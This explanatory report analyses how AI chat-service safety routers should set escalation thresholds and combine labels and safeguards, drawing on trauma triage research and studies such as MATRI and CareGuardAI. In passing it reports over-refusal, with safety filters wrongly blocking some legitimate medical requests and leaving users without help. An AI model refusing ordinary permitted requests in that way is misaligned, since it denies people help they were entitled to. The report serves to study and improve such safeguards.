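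Adding a category to RouteGuard is fairly easy because developers can train a new specialist and update the router while leaving the existing specialists unchanged. Mo and colleagues simulated this by introducing the five domains one at a time, and RouteGuard's category scores held up better than those of single models trained on each new domain in turn. The comparison favours RouteGuard somewhat, because each router update used a 20% sample covering all the domains so far, while the single models were apparently not retrained on earlier domains.

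To add a medical specialist, developers would also need example conversations in which people describe a physical emergency alongside another danger. The router can learn to return two domains only from conversations labeled with both.

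## What a missed escalation and a needless one cost

A router that can return several labels still needs a rule for when each danger is likely enough to act on. The right rule depends on how much harm a missed escalation and a needless one would each do.

### The threshold formula

Let p be the probability that a conversation is dangerous. C_over is the cost of escalating a harmless conversation, and C_under is the cost of failing to escalate a dangerous one. Escalating is a mistake only if the conversation is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_over. Doing nothing is a mistake only if the conversation is dangerous, so its expected cost is p × C_under. Escalation is the cheaper choice when

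p × C_under > (1 − p) × C_over

which rearranges to

p > C_over ÷ (C_over + C_under)

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a needless escalation, the threshold for escalating is 1 ÷ 51, or about 2%. If the two are equally bad, it is 50%. Only the ratio matters, so a service has to decide how many needless escalations it would accept to prevent one miss, but it doesn't have to put a monetary value on a death.

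C_under is the harm the safeguard would have prevented, which may be much less than the harm that occurs. If a crisis notice prevented one suicide attempt for every 100 suicidal people who saw it (an invented figure), C_under for withholding it from one of them would be a hundredth of the harm of an attempt.

The formula assumes that the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 2 in 100 of the conversations scored at 2% really are dangerous. This assumption can easily fail when danger is more common in the test data than in real use. In *Multi-Tier Edge Triage*, Broyde and Joshi (2026) tested safety filters for medical assistants on data in which half the messages broke a rule. Suppose a chat service uses a model calibrated on similar data, but only 150 in 100,000 of its users are in danger. The model's score would have to reach about 93% before the real probability of danger reached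 2%. A developer who set the threshold at a score of 2% would escalate conversations with a real probability as low as about 1 in 33,000. Broyde and Joshi also point out that language models used as judges tend to return a verdict instead of a calibrated score.

The formula also assumes that each type of error always does the same amount of harm. This probably isn't true, since a user who has seen ten needless crisis notices may not read the eleventh.

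Finally, it assumes that reviewers have enough capacity to read every flagged conversation. If they can read only 500 of the day's 1,100, each one they open keeps another waiting. The harm from a needless flag then includes the harm from that delay, so the threshold should rise.

### An example with 100,000 users

Suppose 100,000 people use a chat service and 150 of them are in danger. That share matches OpenAI's estimate of weekly users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A router with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity catches about 142 of them and misses 8. It also flags about 1,000 of the other 99,850 users, so only one flag in eight is correct.

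One warranted escalation in eight is well above the one in 51 that a 2% threshold requires. If a needless escalation counts as 1 unit of harm and a miss as 50, the router's mistakes total about 1,370 units. The total would be 7,500 with no router and 99,850 if everyone were escalated.

Some flags may not be worth acting on even if acting on flags is worthwhile on average. If only two of the 300 lowest-scoring flags involved people in danger, the probability of danger per flag would be 0.7%, and the service should not act on those 300 flags.

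Now suppose the service runs five detectors, one for each kind of risk, each with a specificity of 99%. If their errors are independent, the chance that a harmless user triggers at least one is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%. That is about 4,900 people instead of 1,000. To keep the total at 1%, each detector would need a specificity of about 99.8%. Real detectors often react to the same alarming words, so the true figure would probably fall between 1% and 4.9%.

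### What trauma care accepts

Ambulance crews make a similar decision when they choose whether to take an injured person to the nearest hospital or to a more distant trauma centre with specialist staff for the worst injuries. According to *Effect of under triage on early mortality after major pediatric trauma*, the trauma field has judged its systems by undertriage and overtriage since the American College of Surgeons published its classification of trauma centres in 1976.

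Braken, Amsler and Gross (2018), in *Simple modification of trauma mechanism alarm criteria published for the TraumaNetwork DGU*, report that the College's 2006 recommendations allowed 5–10% undertriage and 30–50% overtriage, and that in 2014 it lowered these to under 5% and 25–35%. Newgard, Fischer and colleagues (2022), in *National guideline for the field triage of injured patients*, still give limits of 5% for undertriage and 35% for overtriage. They explain that trauma systems accept more overtriage to avoid deaths from undertriage.

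The American College of Surgeons' *Resources for Optimal Care of the Injured Patient* (2022), revised in July 2025, requires trauma centres to audit both rates, but its standards on auditing and on calling the trauma team set no numerical limit. The College released a new edition in October 2026, which takes effect in October 2027.

Few systems meet the targets. Newgard and colleagues cite a review that found 14–34% undertriage and 12–31% overtriage, so systems generally stayed within the overtriage limit but missed too many serious injuries. *Efficacy of the Protocol for Trauma Team Activation in Taipei* states that no inclusive trauma system keeps undertriage within the recommended limits while keeping overtriage acceptable.

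Researchers also calculate these percentages in different ways. *Trauma team activation and triage of severely injured patients* notes that Swedish guidelines measure undertriage as a share of severely injured patients, while the American definition measures it as a share of patients who did not get the highest level of response.

The difference is even larger for overtriage. Fuller, Baird and colleagues (2026), in *Major Trauma Triage Study (MATTS)*, express the American target as 95% sensitivity and 65–75% specificity, which means sending 25–35% of less seriously injured patients to a trauma centre. Only 3.1% of the injured patients in the English study had major trauma. A system with 95% sensitivity and 70% specificity would meet the target, but at that base rate about 91% of the patients it sent to trauma centres would not need to be there. Similarly, the router in the example escalates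 1% of harmless users, but 88% of its flags are for harmless users.

### How many needless escalations is one miss worth?

Every change to a triage rule trades missed escalations against needless ones at some rate. Braken and colleagues calculated what would happen if a Swiss hospital changed its criteria for calling the trauma team. *Guidelines for Field Triage of Injured Patients* (Sasser, Hunt and colleagues, 2011) describes a study of 11,892 patients, which estimated that the 2006 American guideline would have sent 1,423 fewer patients to trauma centres and undertriaged 78. The last row of the table assumes that those 78 are among the 1,423.

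| Change | Needless escalations avoided | Extra serious injuries missed | Avoided per miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss hospital: stop counting car and truck passengers in serious crashes | 257 | 8 | 32 |
| Swiss hospital: require a much lower level of consciousness | 28 | 9 | 3 |
| United States: use the 2006 guideline | 1,345 | 78 | 17 |

The first change is worth making if a miss is less than 32 times as bad as a needless call to the trauma team, and the second only if a miss is less than about three times as bad. Both Swiss changes would increase undertriage by nearly the same amount, so they would seem equally good to anyone who looked only at undertriage.

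If a miss really is 50 times as bad as a needless call, the hospital should make neither change. Braken and colleagues nevertheless present the first change as a marked improvement for a minimal increase in undertriage. That may well be a reasonable judgement about trauma teams, but it implies that a miss is less than 32 times as bad as a needless call, and they don't argue for that ratio.

Following the existing criteria would also have been a better way to reduce the hospital's misses than changing them. The trauma team had not treated 80 severely injured patients, and 72 of them met at least one of the criteria, but staff had not followed the list.

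Fuller and colleagues use a measure called net benefit to compare triage rules at different thresholds:

net benefit = sensitivity × base rate − (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate) × odds at the threshold

The odds at the threshold equal C_over ÷ C_under, so the formula multiplies the needless escalations by that ratio before subtracting them from the successful ones. Of the 22 rules the researchers tested on English ambulance records, four offered the best trade-offs. The table applies the formula to their published results and includes the options of sending everyone or no one to a trauma centre.

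| Cost of a miss, compared with a needless trip | Best option | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 85 times | Send everyone | 100% | 0% |
| 25 to 85 times | MATTS sensitive tool | 72% | 76% |
| 12 to 25 times | MATTS balanced tool | 58% | 87% |
| 5 to 12 times | MATTS specific tool | 37% | 95% |
| 3 to 5 times | Trauma Score | 10% | 99% |
| Less than 3 times | Send no one | 0% | 100% |

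None of the 22 rules met the American target. Even if a miss is 50 times as costly as a needless trip, the best available rule misses 28% of major trauma. Missing fewer would require a more accurate rule, because lowering the threshold any further would send too many people needlessly. (Fuller and colleagues applied the rules strictly to the recorded data, so the results leave out paramedics' judgement.)

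An economic analysis can estimate the ratio instead of assuming it. Pollard, Fuller and colleagues (2022), in *An economic evaluation of triage tools for patients with suspected severe injuries*, modelled the lifetime costs and health of injured patients in England. The English health service usually pays up to £20,000 to £30,000 for each extra year of life in full health. With a limit near £20,000, the best triage rule had a sensitivity of 28.4% and a specificity of 88.6%. With a limit near £30,000, the best rule's sensitivity was 87.5% and its specificity 62.8%.

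A change of £10,000 in what the health service will pay therefore moves the acceptable miss rate from about 72% to about 12%. The results also depended on the price of trauma centre care and on whether moderately injured patients benefit from it. For a chat service, whose costs are much less certain, a single precise threshold would look more accurate than it is. It would be better to calculate the best threshold over a range of plausible costs and check how much it changes.

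### Who pays for needless escalation

In a hospital, much of the harm from a needless escalation falls on other patients. Sax and colleagues cite earlier research that links long waits in crowded emergency departments to higher risks of death, hospital admission and readmission within 30 days. These studies cover crowding from every cause, so they don't show how much of the harm comes from overtriage. Needless escalations can also cause delays in a chat service where people review flagged conversations. In the example, reviewers would review roughly seven harmless conversations for every dangerous one, and a person in immediate danger might be waiting behind all seven.

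When a safeguard wrongly refuses a request, the user is left without help. Broyde and Joshi gave Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a fast Google model, 3,600 medical requests, half of them harmful. It caught 93% of the harmful ones but also flagged 6% of the legitimate ones. On a different test, based on a fictional health company's rules, it wrongly flagged only 0.2%. Medical questions are especially difficult because ordinary clinical words often resemble the language of harmful requests. Someone asking about a dangerous dose may be a parent who has just found an open bottle, and refusing to answer could mean missing an emergency as well as restricting them needlessly.

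Needless escalation can also make the router miss more people in danger if users learn to hide what triggers it. If 10% of the people in danger in the example stopped mentioning the danger, the router would catch about 14 fewer of them. At 50 units each, those misses would add about 700 units to the total, compared with 1,000 units for all the needless flags.

A service could look for this effect by comparing users who scored just above the threshold with those who scored just below it. The two groups should be similar except that only the first received the safeguard. If that group later wrote much less about their feelings, the service would have to add that loss to C_over.

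Referral to the police can do far more harm than any of this. The Brazilian farmer spent 54 days in custody after OpenAI reported him. Whether or not that report was right, his detention gives some idea of what a mistaken one could do to a harmless person.

### What a miss costs

Most patients whom triage misses survive, so the average harm from a miss combines many small harms with a few terrible ones. Sasser and colleagues cite a study of 11,398 severely injured adults in Ontario, in which patients first taken to a hospital without a trauma centre had 1.24 times the odds of dying. If 10% of these patients would have died even if taken to a trauma centre first, that odds ratio implies about two extra deaths per 100 missed patients.

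Comparing outcomes without adjusting for severity can make misses look harmless or even beneficial. In the Swiss hospital, 24.2% of the severely injured patients treated by the trauma team died, compared with 8.8% of those the team didn't treat. The missed patients probably had less severe injuries on average, which is partly why staff missed them. A chat service that compared flagged and unflagged users would face the same problem, since flagged users are likely to do worse even if the safeguard helps them.

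The harm from a missed escalation also depends on whether anyone gets a second chance to notice the danger. In the model by Pollard and colleagues, hospitals later transfer about a third of the severely injured patients whom the ambulance crew took to the wrong hospital. Similarly, a router that checks every message can catch a danger in the next message that it missed in the last one. There is no second chance if the user stops writing, or if the router keeps its first label for the whole conversation.

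For AI services, the clearest example of a very harmful missed escalation is probably the Tumbler Ridge account that OpenAI banned without telling the police. To estimate C_under, we would have to multiply the harm of the attack there by the chance that a referral would have prevented it, because a warning might have led to a police visit that changed nothing. One case can't give us that chance. But when several people could die, even a modest chance of preventing it can justify a good deal of intrusion.

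The parental alerts that failed to go off in outside tests of ChatGPT point to a less visible harm. A parent who expects an alert may watch a child less closely, so a safeguard that often fails could be worse than having none.

### A separate threshold for each safeguard

Two safeguards against the same danger can differ greatly in the harm they do. If a user isn't suicidal, a more careful reply wastes a little computing time and may sound stiff, but a message to a friend reveals something private, and a police visit may frighten or injure someone. The table uses invented harm values for one kind of danger, suicidal intent.

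| Safeguard | Cost if needless | Harm prevented if needed | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| More careful reply | 1 | 200 | 0.5% |
| Crisis notice | 2 | 200 | 1% |
| Alert to a trusted contact | 50 | 450 | 10% |
| Call to the police | 500 | 500 | 50% |

One in eight flags (12.5%) in the 100,000-user example is correct. Given the relative harms of missed and needless escalations, that is enough to justify the first three safeguards for a typical flagged user, but far too little to justify calling the police. If the service used a 2% threshold for every safeguard, it would send the police to about seven people who aren't in danger for every one who is. If it used a 50% threshold for every safeguard, it would withhold a phone number from people with a 40% chance of being suicidal.

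The topic of the conversation affects the harm each safeguard could prevent. A crisis notice does little for a heart attack, so a high probability of a heart attack is no reason to show the notice. But the topic alone can't determine the threshold, because all four rows concern the same topic.

Safeguards also affect each other's value. If a crisis notice has already persuaded someone to call a helpline, alerting a friend as well may prevent less harm than assumed in the table. The value of each new safeguard should therefore be calculated from the harm that remains after the earlier ones.

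Human review can make a safeguard usable even if it does a lot of harm when it isn't needed. Suppose reviewers read every flagged conversation in the example, keep 90% of the true flags and dismiss 95% of the false ones. About 128 true flags and 50 false ones remain, so 72% of the remaining flags are correct, which is above even the police threshold in the table. But the reviewers also dismiss the flags for 14 people who were in danger, which raises the total number of misses from 8 to 22. Those 14 people should still get the less harmful safeguards, which don't need to wait for the review.

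Broyde and Joshi found the same problem when software did the second check. They first had a small model pass every message that scored above a single threshold to a larger model for the final decision. Of 500 messages that broke a rule, the small model alone missed 9, but the two together missed 16, because the larger model overturned some correct flags.

Using two thresholds worked better. The small model allowed messages with low scores, blocked those with high scores, and passed on only the uncertain ones. The pair missed between 3 and 6 of the 500, depending on the thresholds, and passed on no more than 6.2% of all messages. They wrongly blocked none of the 500 harmless messages. A large service could still wrongly block many people, because no errors in 500 is consistent with a true rate of up to 0.7%, or about 700 people in 100,000.

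Broyde and Joshi leave each operator to set its own thresholds, based on how well the model separates the operator's real traffic and how many misses the operator will tolerate. To set a threshold for police referrals, OpenAI would need to know how many of the people it reported were harmless and what happened to them afterwards. Neither can be worked out from the number of referrals, which it has published. For trusted-contact alerts, it would need to ask users and their contacts whether the alert helped, including users who turned out not to be in danger.

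## One label, several labels, or urgency first

Even with a separate threshold for each safeguard, a router can fail to act on a message that carries several moderate risks. Suppose it estimates a 0.30 chance of self-harm, a 0.25 chance of a medical emergency and a 0.10 chance of harm to others. If it acts only on risks above 0.5, it will do nothing.

Yet the user may well be in danger. If the three risks are independent, the chance that at least one is present is 1 − (0.70 × 0.75 × 0.90), or about 0.53.

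Real risks are seldom independent, and without assuming independence, the chance of at least one danger could be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.65. It is 0.30 if everyone with one of the two less likely dangers is also at risk of self-harm, and 0.30 + 0.25 + 0.10 = 0.65 if nobody has more than one. The three estimates don't determine where in this range the true figure lies, so a service that wants to know it has to estimate it directly.

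A classifier that must choose exactly one answer can do even worse. Its probabilities must add up to 1, so if the dangers never coincide, "safe" gets the remaining 0.35. "Safe" is then the most likely single answer, even though the message has a 65% chance of being dangerous.

### The same message through four designs

The table assumes that the service has set its thresholds low enough to act on this message.

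| Design | What happens | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| One label, one safeguard | The user gets a crisis notice for self-harm | A medical emergency or a danger to others |
| One careful model for everything above a threshold | A more careful model writes the reply | Anything a reply can't do, such as alerting someone |
| A set of labels, with every matching safeguard | The user gets a crisis notice and advice to call an ambulance, and a reviewer gets the conversation | Which step comes first, and whether two safeguards conflict |
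| Urgency from the worst risk, a set of labels, one safeguard in the lead | The ambulance advice comes first and the crisis line second, and the reviewer sees an urgent case with all three labels | Cases in which the router misjudges which danger is most urgent |

A router limited to one label picks "self-harm", which has a 30% chance of being right. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of the other two dangers is present is 32.5% (1 − 0.75 × 0.90). The router is therefore slightly more likely to miss a real danger than to identify one.

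*Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (2026) gives a formula for this kind of design, in which each category has its own action. If a reply contains a made-up fact, the system replaces it with an admission that it doesn't know, and if the reply is mildly toxic, the system rewrites it. A reply with both faults would get only one of these remedies. The paper suggests the formula as an extension but doesn't test it.

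Some newer systems add a severity level to the label. The model in *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) gives each image, request or response one of five ordered safety levels and at most one of 15 harm categories. Reviewers could use the level to open the worst cases first, but they would still see only one kind of harm for each case.

A router that sends everything above a risk threshold to one careful model, as ChatGPT did in autumn 2025, does not have to identify the danger correctly. But the threshold has to apply to the chance that any danger is present. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, and the router estimates a 0.53 chance of at least one danger but only a 0.30 chance of the most likely one. It will escalate the message only if it compares the 0.53 with the threshold.

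A set of labels, which RouteGuard can already produce, alerts someone to every danger. But the user may receive a helpline number, advice to call an ambulance and a notice about human review all at once. If the helpline comes first, someone having a heart attack might call a counsellor before calling an ambulance.

Putting one safeguard in the lead fixes this. It should be the safeguard for the most urgent danger, even if another danger is more likely. In the example, self-harm is more likely than a medical emergency, but a possible heart attack needs help within minutes. A fixed ranking of dangers would be a mistake, because a user with a mild ache and a loaded gun needs help with the self-harm risk first.

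Designers could also give each segment of a conversation its own single label. *PGuard* (2026) trains a safety model on labels for separate segments of a text, because one label for the whole text gives little information about where a risk appears. A router built this way could label one sentence "self-harm" and the next "medical emergency", so the conversation would have both labels. It would still struggle with a single sentence that contains two risks, such as "I'm going to kill him and then myself".

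### The best case for a single label

A person in crisis may be able to follow only one instruction, and a router that makes one decision can deliver that instruction quickly. A single label also puts one team in charge. If a conversation goes to both a self-harm team and a violence team, each may assume the other is handling it.

Single labels are also much easier to audit. With 15 kinds of risk, a single-label router has 16 outcomes (including "safe"), and a company can write and test a reply for each. A router that can return any combination has 2¹⁵, or 32,768, outcomes. Nobody will test them all, and some untested combinations will produce contradictory replies, such as one that tells the user both to stay on the line with a counsellor and to hang up and call an ambulance.

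Acting on self-harm alone would also cause fewer false alarms. In the example, it triggers an average of 0.70 needless safeguards per message, compared with 0.70 + 0.75 + 0.90 = 2.35 if the service acts on all three risks. The two extra labels catch another 0.35 dangers per message but add 1.65 needless safeguards, or nearly five for each extra danger caught. These averages are the same whether or not the risks are independent.

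However, the average combines two very different labels. Acting on the medical risk produces three needless safeguards for each real emergency (0.75 ÷ 0.25), while acting on harm to others produces nine (0.90 ÷ 0.10). By the threshold formula, medical advice is worth giving if a miss is more than three times as bad as a needless warning. Two sentences about chest pain easily meet that test, but nine needless police visits for each justified one would be very hard to defend. False alarms are therefore a good reason to be careful about which safeguards a label triggers, but not a good reason to record only one label.

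The other arguments also have partial answers. Separate checks can run at the same time, one named person can be responsible for a conversation with two labels, and one model can write a single reply that covers both dangers. The audit problem is harder to eliminate, but a service can reduce it by testing every pair of labels that calls for different safeguards and sending rarer combinations to a human.

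### When one label is enough

Giving a conversation a single label does little harm if the same safeguard handles all its risks, as with ChatGPT's router in autumn 2025, and if the person or model that takes over reads the whole conversation.

A single label can also be the better choice if dangers rarely occur together and the router can tell them apart. Suppose, with invented figures, that a single-label router finds the main danger in 95% of dangerous conversations, while a label-set router, which has a harder task, finds each danger 92% of the time. If n of every 100 dangerous conversations contain a second danger that needs its own safeguard, the single-label router finds 95 dangers and the label-set router finds 0.92 × (100 + n). The label-set router finds more when n is above about 3.3.

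In CRADLE Bench, 15% of crisis posts have two or more labels. That share is only a rough guide, but it is far enough above 3% that a service should check its own figure before assuming it is lower.

A single label can fail even when risks rarely occur together, if the router cannot reliably identify which risk is present. Suppose the three risks in the example never coincide. The label "self-harm" would be right for 30% of such users, but another 35% would have one of the other two risks and get the wrong safeguard.

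A single label fails most seriously when the dangers need different people to respond, or when one is much more urgent than the other. It also fails if the router keeps its first label for the whole conversation.

### When one safeguard makes another danger worse

Suppose a 15-year-old tells a chatbot that they want to die and that their father beats them. The father's account is linked to theirs, and the service, like ChatGPT, can alert a parent to a serious self-harm concern. An alert would make sense in most families, but here it could lead the father to ask what his child has said about him, and he might punish the child or take away the phone they were using to get help.

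Neither label works well alone. If the service labels the conversation "self-harm", it alerts the father. If it uses "abuse" instead, it may not send the alert, but it also won't provide the crisis line. If it uses both labels and triggers every matching safeguard, the father still gets the alert, so a label has to be able to block a safeguard as well as add one.

For each label l in the set L, let S(l) be the safeguards it calls for and B(l) the safeguards it blocks. The service should then use

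⋃ S(l) − ⋃ B(l), over every l in L

In this case, the service responds to the "self-harm" label by offering a crisis line and alerting the parent. It responds to the "abuse" label by offering a child protection helpline, requesting urgent human review and blocking the alert to the parent. With both labels, the teenager gets the crisis line, the helpline and the review, and the service does not contact the father.

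The service also needs a rule for which of the remaining safeguards comes first. If the teenager has already taken pills, calling an ambulance has to come first, even though the hospital may then contact the father. The rule should also replace any safeguard it blocks, because otherwise there could be no adult who knows that the child is suicidal. A reviewer might look for another adult the teenager trusts, or contact child protection services.

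The service should block the alert when abuse is likely enough that sending it would do more harm than good on average. Suppose, using invented figures, that the alert prevents 100 units of harm if the parent is safe and causes 300 if the parent is the abuser. If a is the probability of abuse, the alert is worth sending only when 100 × (1 − a) > 300 × a, which means a is below 25%. A service that blocked alerts only when abuse was more likely than not would send many that did more harm than good. But blocking every alert after a complaint about a parent would also be wrong, because many suicidal teenagers have argued with a parent who would help them.

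### Asking before routing

The service could reduce some of this uncertainty by asking the teenager whether it would be safe for their father to know. *CareGuardAI* (Nasarian, Neog and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that asks for missing facts before it answers medical questions.

A small language model first puts the patient's question into a risk category and looks for signs of vulnerability, such as pregnancy, age or poor access to care. It asks multiple-choice questions, such as how severe the symptoms are, only if important facts are missing. The answers can move the case into a stricter category, and fixed rules then turn the category into instructions for a larger model, such as not to prescribe.

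Two other checks score the draft reply from 1 to 5, one for clinical safety and one for false or unsupported claims. The system releases the reply only if both scores are 2 or lower. Otherwise it revises the reply, up to three times, and blocks it if either score is still above 2.

The researchers tested the questioning and instruction stage on 466 deliberately difficult patient queries. GPT-4o-mini gave unsafe advice in 19.7% of its replies when used alone and in 2.8% when given the instructions. For prescription requests, the rate fell from 57.7% to 11.3%. The full process took about 13.8 seconds per query.

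These results don't show how much the questions helped, because the same stage also classified the query and added safety instructions, and the study didn't test that stage without the questions. The study counts a reply as unsafe if it diagnoses or prescribes without proper context, so a system could score well by sending nearly everyone to a doctor. Nasarian and colleagues acknowledge that their system may refer low-risk patients unnecessarily and has no clinician oversight.

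The idea is still promising for a message with several moderate risks. Suppose the service asks the user in the example whether the chest pain is there right now, and that 80% of people with a medical emergency say yes, as do 10% of everyone else (both figures are invented). A "yes" then raises the chance of a medical emergency from 25% to 73%, and a "no" lowers it to 7%.

A 7% chance of a heart attack is too high to ignore, so the message that asks the question should also tell the user when to call an ambulance. This protects even users who never answer. A frightened person may take minutes to reply, so the 13.8 seconds of computing is probably the smaller part of the delay.

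### Routing by stage, symptom and severity

Jha, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *MATRI*, tested a router that classifies a message's urgency and kind separately. The router is part of a WhatsApp chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and newborns for users in India.

The router first works out the life stage (pregnancy, after birth, or newborn) from phrases in the message or from the user's records, and assumes pregnancy if it finds no clue. It then checks for danger signs using fixed patterns, which cover six kinds of emergency (including heavy bleeding, seizures, suicidal thoughts and domestic violence) and four kinds of problem that need care the same day. If no pattern matches, the router compares the message with 22 descriptions of emergency symptoms and escalates it if the wording is similar enough.

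The result is one of three levels: emergency care now, care the same day, or an ordinary answer. The stage can change the level, because the same broad complaint may be more dangerous in a newborn than in an adult. For the two urgent levels, the user gets advice that experts wrote in advance. For ordinary answers, a language model drafts a response from medical guidelines, and a further check of the draft can still escalate the case.

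For the main test, the project's partners wrote 150 patient profiles, and the researchers turned each into three messages, one each in English, Hindi and Assamese, for 450 trials. The system escalated 239 of the 270 trials in which the patient needed care (88.5%) and missed 31. It also escalated 24 of the 180 in which the patient didn't (13.3%). Most of the escalations (160 of 263) came from the check on the draft answer, so the first router would have missed many more cases on its own.

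The system chose the exact level in only 66.4% of trials. The published counts allow a breakdown.

| Correct level | Emergency now | Same day | Ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency now (135) | 117 | 14 | 4 |
| Same day (135) | 82 | 26 | 27 |

Only 26 of the 135 same-day cases got same-day advice, while 82 got emergency advice. Many of the people this system would send to a hospital as emergencies could therefore wait a few hours. Weilnhammer and colleagues found almost the same weakness in chatbots.

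The system also returns to a single label once it decides that a case is an emergency. It then chooses one of three templates: mental health crisis, domestic violence or medical emergency. A pregnant woman who writes that her husband hit her and that she is bleeding heavily matches both the violence and the bleeding patterns, but she gets either a domestic violence helpline or an instruction to seek emergency care, not both. A better version would give the medical instruction first and the helpline below it, as long as the message wouldn't endanger her if her husband saw it.

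Evidence from real users is more limited. Among 781 real questions, the system used an expert template 17 times, and experts judged 15 of those decisions correct. They didn't check the other questions for missed emergencies in the same way. In a randomised pilot, users of the new chatbot sent 1.57 times as many messages as users of the older system. This suggests that people found the new chatbot more useful, but Jha and colleagues are clear that the result isn't evidence of better health.

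### "No wrong door"

Many health services treat mental illness and addiction separately, which creates a long-running version of the single-label problem. In England, 74% of people who started drug and alcohol treatment in 2024–25 also needed mental health treatment, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Co-occurring mental health and substance use delivery framework* (2025). The framework cites a review which found that mental health services too often exclude people until they have resolved their drug problem, while drug services exclude them until they have resolved their mental health problem.

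Staff in North East England describe the same thing in *Care professionals' accounts of providing support and treatment*. Patients often had to cut down their drinking before they could get help for depression. This weakens the argument that a single label makes responsibility clear, since two services with clear responsibilities can both turn the same person away.

Many services have responded with a policy called "no wrong door", but its meaning varies. SAMHSA, the US agency responsible for these services, defines it in *Screening and Treatment of Co-Occurring Disorders* as screening everyone for both conditions, whichever service they come to. *Frontline staff experiences of bridging dual diagnosis treatments* describes a Danish programme in which staff should avoid rejecting patients and should link them directly to the other service. The English version goes further, in that treatment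 for both conditions should be available through every contact point.

The English framework also advises services not to focus on a "primary diagnosis" or a fixed order of care. Putting one safeguard first is compatible with this advice because it causes a different kind of delay. A crisis line can appear a few lines below the advice to call an ambulance, so the user gets the number without having to recover from the chest pain first. The patients in North East England, by contrast, might have to wait until they had changed how much they drank.

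Adoption has been slow. The Department of Health and Social Care admits that compliance with earlier guidance has been limited. *Adoption of Integrated Care* (Edmonds, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that about half of outpatient mental health and addiction facilities in the United States had a programme for treating both conditions together in 2020.

Researchers have mostly tested joint treatment, known as integrated care, rather than the policy of accepting patients at whichever service they approach first. Cochrane's *Psychosocial interventions for people with both severe mental illness and substance misuse* reviewed 41 trials with 4,024 participants. Over three years, integrated care showed no clear advantage over standard care in keeping people in treatment, preventing deaths or reducing drug use. But the evidence was mostly of low quality, and the estimate for deaths was consistent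 with anything from a 61% lower risk to one more than three times as high.

*Collaborative Care for Opioid Use Disorder and Mental Illness* (Watkins, Osilla and colleagues, 2025), a more recent trial and larger than most of these, randomly assigned 797 adults with opioid addiction and depression or post-traumatic stress disorder to coordinated care or an improved version of usual care. Both groups got better, with no significant difference between them after six months. Only 56.5% of the coordinated-care group received its key elements, so the trial may understate the full programme's effect. The researchers also excluded people who were actively suicidal, which limits how far the result applies to people in crisis.

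Other evidence is more favourable but weaker. *Health outcomes and service use patterns* (Glover‐Wright, Coupe and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 28 studies of services that put mental health and addiction specialists in the same place, and found signs of less drug use, milder psychiatric symptoms and fewer emergency visits. But 13 of the studies had no comparison group, so some patients may have improved anyway, and the review couldn't separate the effect of sharing a building from that of better coordination.

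Services are also hard to change. Assefa, Ford and colleagues (2019), in *Implementing integrated services in routine behavioral health care*, randomly assigned 49 addiction treatment organisations to a year of coaching or a waiting list. On a five-point scale of how well they could treat both conditions, the coached organisations improved by 0.76 points and the others by 0.64, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About half of the coached organisations didn't take part fully.

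These results don't show that treating one condition is as good as treating both. In the trials covered by *Effectiveness of Psychosocial Interventions for Adults With Substance Use Disorder*, an overview of earlier reviews, "treatment as usual" also addressed both the addiction and the mental disorder. Watkins and colleagues likewise offered clinicians training that they could use with patients in either group. Such trials compare two ways of helping with both problems, so they can't measure the harm to a patient whom a service turns away because of the second problem.

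A chat service could measure something closer to that. It could check for a second danger in a random half of the conversations it already flags, add the extra safeguard where it finds one, and have reviewers read a sample from both halves. The reviewers could count how many users with two dangers got help for only one, and how many harmless users got an extra warning. Checking for a second danger takes very little computing, whereas a hospital has to find staff to treat both conditions.
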